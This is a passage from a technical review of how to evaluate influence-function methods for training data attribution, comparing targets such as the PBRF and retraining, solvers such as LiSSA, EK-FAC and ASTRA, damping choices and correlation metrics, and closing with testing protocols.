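The last row limits the main result, because the near-zero linearisation errors in the large table apply to removing a single example and do not carry over to groups. The paper calls the values from 0.1 to 0.9 percentages, but they may be fractions of the dataset. If they are percentages, the range in which the tangent becomes unreliable includes removing as few as six of the 6,000 images.

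### Larger networks

All these networks are small by current standards. The transformer, the only language model, had the largest errors in both of the last two columns. Nobody appears to have published a replication of all five steps on a larger model, and later work mostly cites the result. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) repeats the list of five error sources. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) acknowledges that the linearised response may not follow true re-optimisation unless ε is tiny, and describes the response as approximating the PBRF instead.

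*Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) provides a partial check at larger scale. It compares LiSSA with the PBRF on ImageNet, using ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 (11 and 25 million parameters). Klochkov and Liu computed the influence of each of 25 randomly chosen training images on each of 500 randomly chosen test images both ways. This comparison covers the last two steps of the chain combined and none of the three gaps.

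The two methods agreed closely for some training images, both gave values barely distinguishable from zero for others, and both gave large values that disagreed for a third group. The third group is the most worrying because users act on large influences.

Klochkov and Liu suggest that fine-tuning on the PBRF objective moved the model too far for the quadratic approximation to hold, but their settings make this doubtful. They changed the example's weight by only 10⁻⁸, about an eightieth of its full weight in a dataset of 1.2 million images, and they chose LiSSA's settings for a damping of 5, which is 5,000 times the usual value in the original study. The length of the linearised response is therefore at most ε‖∇ℓ‖/λ, or 2 × 10⁻⁹ times the gradient's length. Unless the gradients were enormous, errors from estimating curvature on small batches seem a likelier cause.

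They show that LiSSA may not converge if the batch is too small, even with a step size within the usual limit, and they recommend at least 100 images per batch for ResNet-18. In their test, averaging ten runs with batches of 10 images converged more slowly than one run with batches of 100, although both used the same amount of data.

Their convergence bound is also relevant to the original decomposition. On average over batches, each LiSSA step multiplies the remaining error by at most 1 − λη, where η is the step size. With λ = 0.001 and the largest step size that Bae and colleagues tried, 0.1, the bound guarantees only that 5,000 steps reduce the error to 61 percent of its starting value. This worst case arises in directions with almost no curvature. Movement in those directions hardly changes the training outputs, so a solver error of 0.001 on the training set can be much larger on a test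 input whose output depends on those directions.

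## Which target to use when comparing algorithms

Changing the target can reverse the result of a comparison. On the five-example model with λ = 0.2, the damped estimate for removing the example with answer 6 is −0.75. An estimator that leaves out the damping and inverts only the coordinate with curvature returns −0.90. The table gives the absolute error of both against five targets.

| Target | Value | Error of damped estimate | Error of undamped estimate |
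|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised PBRF | −0.75 | 0 | 0.15 |
| PBRF | −0.90 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Two-stage retraining, to convergence | −1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Cold start, same training time | −0.83 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Warm start, to convergence | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Each estimate is clearly more accurate for two of the targets, and the two are almost equally accurate for the cold start. The undamped estimate matches the PBRF only by coincidence. It leaves out both the penalty λ and the fifth of the curvature lost when the example is removed, and these omissions cancel when λ and the lost curvature both equal 0.2. With λ = 1, the PBRF is −0.50, and the undamped estimate is off by 0.40, while the damped one (now −0.45) is off by 0.05.

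The two estimators would have the same rank correlation with any target, because the undamped estimate is 1.2 times the damped one for every example.

### Solving the linear system more accurately

Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF to compare EK-FAC, LiSSA and the plain dot product of the training and query gradients, which replaces the curvature matrix with the identity. They ruled out retraining because it took too much compute and because they accepted the argument that influence functions do not approximate it.

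They trained small fully connected networks on Concrete, Energy, MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For each of ten test examples, they estimated the influence of 500 random training examples and computed the Pearson correlation between these estimates and the PBRF, which they optimised to convergence. They repeated the test on a language model with 810 million parameters, where they ran many optimisation steps but could not be sure they had reached the minimum.

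On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA both correlated better with the PBRF than the gradient product did. EK-FAC scored about as well as LiSSA and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries, because LiSSA has to solve a new system for each one.

The result is good evidence that curvature helps to predict the PBRF, but weaker evidence that EK-FAC solves the damped system accurately, since two inaccurate solvers can also tie. LiSSA ran for one step per training example, which is only about 700 steps on Concrete and may have been too few. Comparing the estimates with the exact solution of the linear system would have settled how accurate they were.

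*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a more accurate solver also predicts retraining better. Its algorithm, ASTRA, combines EK-FAC with LiSSA. LiSSA is slow because it must use the same step size in every direction. If the largest eigenvalue is 1, the step size cannot be much above 1. With a step size of 1 and λ = 0.001, each step removes only 0.2 percent of the remaining error in a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.001, so two thirds of the initial error is left after 200 steps.

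ASTRA multiplies each LiSSA step by the inverse of the damped EK-FAC matrix, which lengthens the step where curvature is low. Suppose the EK-FAC estimate of the small eigenvalue is 0.003, which is wrong. Each full step then halves the error in that direction, and ten steps reduce it to 0.1 percent of its original size. With a step size of 1 and a start from zero, the first step returns the EK-FAC answer, and further steps correct it towards the exact solution. In the experiments, this took a few hundred extra steps per query.

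Wang and colleagues tracked two quantities while the solvers ran, using one query on each of four datasets. The first was the quadratic objective ½uᵀ(G + λI)u − vᵀu. The gap between this objective and its minimum is half the squared solver error, weighted by curvature, so it measures the solver against the exact damped solution, as the linearised PBRF does. The second was the linear datamodeling score (LDS) that the solution would achieve if the solver stopped at that step. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while LiSSA's LDS rose slowly.

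They then compared ASTRA with EK-FAC in seven settings:

- fully connected networks on Concrete, Parkinsons (another regression task), MNIST and FashionMNIST;
- a fully connected network on FashionMNIST with 30 percent random labels, stopped after three epochs;
- a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images;
- GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,656 sequences of Wikipedia text.

For each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the training set. On each half, they trained 100 models for the regression tasks, 50 for the image tasks and 10 for GPT-2, and averaged the measured outcomes over seeds. EK-FAC and ASTRA used the same λ.

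ASTRA raised the LDS in almost every setting. The LDS reached about 0.5 in many settings with scores from a single model, and averaging scores over several models often raised it to 0.6. The gain was largest on CIFAR-10, where averaged ASTRA scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes additional simplifying assumptions in convolutional layers, which leaves more error for ASTRA to correct.

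This is the most direct evidence that a lower solver error leads to better predictions of retraining, because both estimators use the same gradients, λ and trained models. The scores for GPT-2 are harder to interpret than the others. If the variance between seeds were ten times the variance between subsets, a perfect estimator could reach a Pearson correlation of at most 0.95 with 100 runs per subset, and 0.71 with ten.

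Wang and colleagues also applied ASTRA to SOURCE, the segmented form of the unrolled derivative. They found that more accurate inverses improved the LDS, but found no evidence that carrying earlier changes forward more accurately did. Making one part of an estimator more accurate may therefore not improve the LDS.

### The role of low-curvature directions

To find out where the gain came from, Wang and colleagues projected the MNIST and FashionMNIST solutions onto directions with EK-FAC eigenvalues above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.00001. Keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the LDS considerably. During the LiSSA runs, those directions converged first, and the LDS kept rising as the lower-curvature directions converged.

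The extra damping that comes from stopping LiSSA early mainly affects these directions. After J steps of size α, the total damping is roughly

λ + 1/(αJ)

With the 5,000 steps Bae and colleagues used and their largest step size, 0.1, the extra damping is 0.002, twice the λ of 0.001 they set for most networks. So two papers that report the same λ may have used very different effective damping.

The importance of these directions also affects how an evaluator should measure errors in the curvature matrix. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to compute the full Hessian, trained on 1,617 digit images of 8 × 8 pixels. They replaced the Hessian with matrices that are easier to compute, in four steps: G, a block-diagonal G that drops the interactions between layers, EK-FAC, and K-FAC, which lacks EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction.

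For every matrix Ĥ, they solved Ĥu = v for training gradients v and measured the squared length of Hu − v relative to that of v. They also measured the LDS on 100 random halves of the data, with 50 seeds each. Lower error generally went with a higher LDS. The full Hessian did best or about as well as G, followed by block-diagonal G, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

The table splits the difference between the Hessian and K-FAC into the four steps. Each cell gives the step's percentage share of the added error, then of the lost LDS. A negative LDS share means the LDS rose at that step.

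| Network and training | Hessian to G | To block-diagonal G | To EK-FAC | To K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, width 16, 10 epochs | 4 / 72 | 7 / 13 | 30 / −2 | 60 / 18 |
| 8 layers, width 16, 100 epochs | 3 / 19 | 13 / 26 | 27 / 30 | 58 / 24 |
| 8 layers, width 16, 1,000 epochs | 0 / 5 | 8 / 47 | 51 / 9 | 41 / 39 |
| 4 layers, width 16, 100 epochs | 0 / 40 | 9 / 25 | 39 / 12 | 52 / 24 |
| 1 layer, width 16, 100 epochs | 0 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 29 / 34 | 65 / 46 |
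| 1 layer, width 32, 100 epochs | 1 / 12 | 20 / 47 | 9 / 10 | 70 / 31 |
| 1 layer, width 64, 100 epochs | 4 / 19 | 22 / 25 | 39 / 21 | 35 / 35 |
| 1 layer, width 128, 100 epochs | 9 / 14 | 20 / 43 | 26 / 10 | 45 / 32 |

The abstract attributes most of the error and most of the loss in influence quality to K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues. The table partly supports the claim about error, because the last step adds the largest share of the error in six of the eight settings. It does not support the claim about influence quality. The last step accounts for less than half of the lost LDS in every setting and causes the largest loss in only two, while dropping the interactions between layers causes the largest loss in three.

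An approximation step's share of the error can differ widely from its share of the lost LDS. After ten epochs, replacing the Hessian with G accounts for 4 percent of the error but 72 percent of the lost LDS, while the step to EK-FAC adds 30 percent of the error and slightly raises the LDS. Some of this could be noise, particularly after 1,000 epochs, when the methods' scores are close and each share is a fraction of a small total.

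Another possible explanation is that Hong and colleagues' error measure gives little weight to the low-curvature directions that mattered in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Suppose there are two directions, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and the training and query gradients both have components of 1 and 0.1 along them. Each direction then contributes 1 to the influence, for a total of 2. If an approximation doubles one of the curvatures, the influence falls to 1.5 whichever one it is, but the error measure is 0.25 for the first and only 0.0025 for the second. An evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing both residuals and influence scores on real queries.

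The linearised PBRF can also rank curvature matrices differently from retraining. In their short training runs of ten epochs, the Hessian did clearly better than G when judged against retraining, but G always does better against the linearised PBRF because that target already contains G. The linearised PBRF therefore cannot be used to test whether G is a good replacement for the Hessian.

### When a gain disappears or reverses

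Solving the linear system more accurately helps predict retraining only if the system itself describes retraining reasonably well. Damping, unfinished training and seed noise can each make it a poor description.

With too little damping, a more accurate solver can do worse against retraining. For example, a direction might have a curvature of 0.001 in a training run whose learning rates sum to 100. If the example's gradient stays constant, the unrolled derivative multiplies the gradient along that direction by about 95. An exact solve with λ = 0.0001 multiplies it by 909, which overstates the effect almost tenfold. LiSSA stopped after a hundred steps of size 1 also gives about 95. Running it for longer would reduce its error against the linearised PBRF but increase its error against retraining. With λ = 0.01, the exact solve gives 91, and running LiSSA for longer would reduce both errors.

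This second λ is one divided by the sum of the learning rates, the rule that SOURCE implies. Wang and colleagues averaged its values for three segments of training, so their exact solutions were on roughly the right scale for retraining. The rule matches the unrolled factor at very low and very high curvature, and is at most 23 percent below it in between. But too small a λ does not always cause a reversal. In the experiment on low-curvature directions, they set λ to 0.0001, about a fiftieth of what the rule gives for those networks, and the LDS still rose as the solvers progressed.

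The influence estimate ignores the training history, and a better solver cannot recover it. When training is unfinished, a more accurate solution can therefore move the estimate closer to the retraining result for one example and further from it for another. On the five-example model, replacing one step of LiSSA with the exact solution changes the estimate for the outlier from −0.63 to −0.75, which is closer to the −0.83 from retraining for the same length of time. For an example with answer 1, the same replacement changes the estimate from +0.07 to +0.083, which is further from the retraining result of +0.008.

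Seed noise usually hides a gain instead of reversing it. Wang and colleagues averaged the measured outcomes over many seeds, but a score computed from one trained model still contains variation specific to that model. Suppose the true effects of the subsets have a variance of 1, each model adds independent variation with variance 1, and an inaccurate solver adds an error with variance 0.5 that is the same for every model. Removing the solver error raises the correlation between a single model's scores and the true effects from 0.63 to 0.71. If we first average the scores of ten models, removing the error raises the correlation from 0.79 to 0.95.

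On FashionMNIST, averaging scores across trained models made ASTRA's advantage over EK-FAC much clearer. A small gain from a single model is therefore weak evidence that the solver hardly matters. But if a comparison uses averaged scores, someone with only one trained model cannot expect the reported gain.

### Choosing the damping fairly

The four studies choose their damping in different ways. Grosse and colleagues set the damping λ in each layer to a tenth of the mean EK-FAC eigenvalue, so a matching PBRF would need a different distance penalty for each layer. Wang and colleagues' rule gives values from 0.0009 for Parkinsons to 0.10 for the network stopped after three epochs.

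Hong and colleagues used no damping because they thought it would make the comparison between matrices unfair. Instead, they inverted only the eigenvalues with a magnitude above 0.0001 and set the rest of the inverse to zero. This cutoff can also make the comparison unfair, because each approximation has its own eigenvalues and the cutoff can therefore discard different directions for different matrices. Some of the error they attribute to K-FAC may come from this. They did not test other cutoffs.

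Differences between the algorithms could also shrink at practical levels of damping. If the true eigenvalue is 0.001 and an approximation gives 0.0001, the undamped estimate in that direction is ten times too large. With damping of λ = 0.01, it is only 9 percent too large.

Comparing two solvers requires using the same λ for both. When the claim is about which method best predicts retraining, each method may tune λ like any other setting. Wang and colleagues gave EK-FAC and ASTRA the same untuned λ, which isolates the effect of the solver but doesn't show how much of EK-FAC's deficit a better λ would remove.

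An evaluator who tunes λ needs to choose it on some queries and retrained subsets and report the score on others. Suppose the evaluator instead tries ten values of λ and reports the highest LDS from the same data. If the ten settings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 0.02, the best will appear about 0.03 better than it is. Scores at neighbouring values of λ tend to rise and fall together, so the real bias is smaller, but it still favours the method with more settings to try.

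The PBRF is unsuitable for tuning λ. If the target's λ changes with the estimator's, the comparison favours heavy damping. If the target's λ stays fixed, the best estimator will tend to have a similar λ, even if that value predicts retraining poorly.

### Comparing methods without a shared linear system

Some attribution methods do not solve a linear system. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence by randomly perturbing the trained model. Its sampler starts at the final parameters and takes gradient steps on the training loss, with added random noise and a pull back towards θs. At each step, it records the losses on the training examples and the queries. If the losses on a training example and a query tend to rise together, the example probably helps with that query.

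For a quadratic loss, we can check how this relates to the damped estimate. The sampler draws parameters with a probability proportional to

exp(−N C(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θs‖²)

where γ sets the strength of the pull. This is a normal distribution with covariance (NH + γI)⁻¹. To first order, the covariance between the example's loss ℓ and the query q is then

∇qᵀ(NH + γI)⁻¹∇ℓ = (1/N) ∇qᵀ(H + (γ/N)I)⁻¹∇ℓ

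This is the damped estimate for removing the example, with λ = γ/N. But the gradients are evaluated at the centre of the distribution, which is θs only if training has converged.

On the five-example model with γ = 1, the distribution of θ₁ has a variance of 1/6. It is centred on 1.92 because the sampler uses the real training loss and drifts towards its minimum. The predicted effect of removing the outlier is (1.92 − 6)/6, or −0.68. This is a linear approximation to the proximal response's removal effect, which is −0.82 after subtracting the drift. Against the PBRF value of −0.90, the method would score worse than the ordinary damped estimate of −0.75, partly because it approximates a different response.

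Retraining is therefore a neutral target for comparing this method with EK-FAC, whereas the PBRF and the linearised PBRF are not. Kreer and colleagues trained ResNet-9 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and repeated the experiment five times. Their method's LDS matched EK-FAC's within the margin of error, though it was slightly lower on larger datasets and slightly higher on smaller ones. Both methods beat TRAK and gradient similarity, and EK-FAC was about five times faster than their method. On Pythia-14M, a small language model, EK-FAC had the higher LDS, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling.

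They also measured running time on larger Pythia models, using 400 training sequences and 18 queries. For the largest models, their method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC. Retraining took too much compute at that scale, so they did not measure the method's accuracy there. The speed advantage and the match in accuracy therefore come from different models, and EK-FAC had the higher LDS on the only language model where they measured it.

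The choice of baseline also limits what the CIFAR-10 result shows. Kreer and colleagues treat EK-FAC as the state of the art, but Wang and colleagues got more than twice EK-FAC's LDS on a ResNet-9 by solving the same kind of linear system more accurately. The two experiments used different training sets and queries, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, a method that ties with EK-FAC on a convolutional network may score well below a converged influence estimate.

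### Pearson or rank correlation

Grosse and colleagues measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, whereas the LDS uses the Spearman rank correlation. The choice matters because a few training examples often have much larger influence than the rest. In Grosse and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter language model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

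Suppose one of 500 examples has a true effect of 100, and the effects of the other 499 have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An estimator that gets the large effect right but returns unrelated values of the same typical size for the others has a Pearson correlation of about 0.95 and a Spearman correlation near zero. The Pearson correlation is more relevant for someone looking for the single most important example, but it is misleading for someone who wants to rank the whole dataset.

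The LDS ranks subsets rather than single examples, using the sum of the scores in each subset. Wang and colleagues point out that one example with a badly inflated score can spoil it, because the sums then depend mainly on whether a subset contains that example. A test that removes only the highest-ranked examples is less sensitive to such errors elsewhere in the ranking.

Neither correlation shows whether the predicted changes are the right size. An evaluator can check this by regressing the measured changes on the predicted ones. A slope of 1 means the sizes are right on average, and a slope of 2 means the estimates are half as large as they should be.

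### What each target costs and supports

In the table, "run" means a full training run unless stated otherwise.

| Target | Cost per removal | Noise | Errors it detects | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised PBRF | One accurate linear solve | None with full-data curvature | Solver error, and curvature error relative to G | The algorithm computes the damped estimate accurately |
| PBRF | One fine-tuning run | Low | The above plus linearisation error | The estimate predicts a local response at this λ |
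| Unrolled derivative | One pass through the run per example, or per query for all examples | None for a fixed run | Ignoring the training path | The estimate matches this run's sensitivity to small weight changes |
| Warm start | One shortened run | Moderate, plus drift | All errors, mixed with longer training | The estimate predicts the result of further training without the example |
| Two-stage retraining | One shortened run, plus a shared baseline | Grows with the length of the second stage | All errors over that stage | The estimate predicts the effect of removal during further training |
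| Cold start, averaged over seeds | Up to hundreds of runs | High before averaging | All errors, including size | The estimate predicts the average effect of never using the example |
| LDS | 100 or more runs, shared by all examples and queries | Moderate, with a measurable ceiling | Errors in the relative size of scores | The scores rank random changes to the dataset |
| Removing a chosen group | Several runs per group | Often lower, because the effect is larger | All errors, including interactions | The estimate predicts the effect of removing this source or topic |

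A good comparison usually needs one target from near the top of the table, which isolates one kind of error with little compute, and one from near the bottom, which is closer to the questions users ask.

### Testing a new solver

For a new solver, the first target is the exact damped solution.

1. Fix the gradients, the curvature matrix, the layers included and λ, and use them for every solver.
2. Compute a reference solution directly on a small network. On a larger one, run conjugate gradient on the full dataset until the residual divided by λ is small compared with the solution.
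3. Plot the error against computing time, both for the solution and for the influence scores on real queries. Tune the step size of every solver with equal care. Wang and colleagues had to use step sizes from 0.01 to 1 for LiSSA on different datasets, while 0.01 worked for ASTRA on all four.
4. Repeat the test with a smaller λ, which makes the system harder to solve.
5. Compute the LDS at several points while the solver runs, with scores from one model and averaged over several.

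A solver with lower error may be better even if the LDS does not rise. The evaluator should check λ and the noise ceiling before concluding that solver accuracy no longer matters.

### Testing a new curvature approximation

The reference for comparing algorithms is an exact solve with the matrix that the algorithm approximates. For a method such as EK-FAC, that matrix is G. To test whether G itself is adequate, the reference is an exact solve with the full Hessian. Changing one approximation at a time, as Hong and colleagues did, shows which one causes an error. Each matrix needs an accurate solver so that solver error does not affect the comparison.

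Using the same damping λ for every matrix shows which approximation is closer to the reference. Finding out whether users would gain anything requires tuning λ separately for each matrix, because an approximation that overestimates small eigenvalues already behaves as if it had extra damping.

The final test is retraining, on both a converged network and one stopped early, because Hong and colleagues found that training length affected which approximation reduced accuracy the most. The test should also include the kinds of layers the method will be used on. Tests on small fully connected networks alone would have missed the large loss of accuracy that Wang and colleagues found in a convolutional network.

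### Testing a new attribution method

Retraining has to be the first target because a new method may approximate a different response. The evaluator starts by naming the change to the training data that users care about. Retraining on random subsets suits a claim about ranking a whole dataset, but a claim about removing an author's work requires retraining without that work.

1. Train at least two models with independent seeds on each altered dataset, and use their agreement to estimate the noise ceiling.
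2. Set aside some subsets and queries for tuning, and allow every method the same number of trials.
3. Include the gradient dot product and a converged influence estimate among the baselines, as well as EK-FAC.
4. Report the rank correlation, the slope and the uncertainty of the difference between methods, using the same retrained models for all of them.
5. Remove the group with the largest predicted effect and a random group of the same size, retrain with several seeds, and compare the changes with the predictions.
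6. Measure accuracy and running time on the same model.

If the method loses the comparison, the PBRF and the linearised PBRF can help explain why, provided that the method is meant to approximate them. A better solver will not fix a method that matches the PBRF but fails to predict retraining results.
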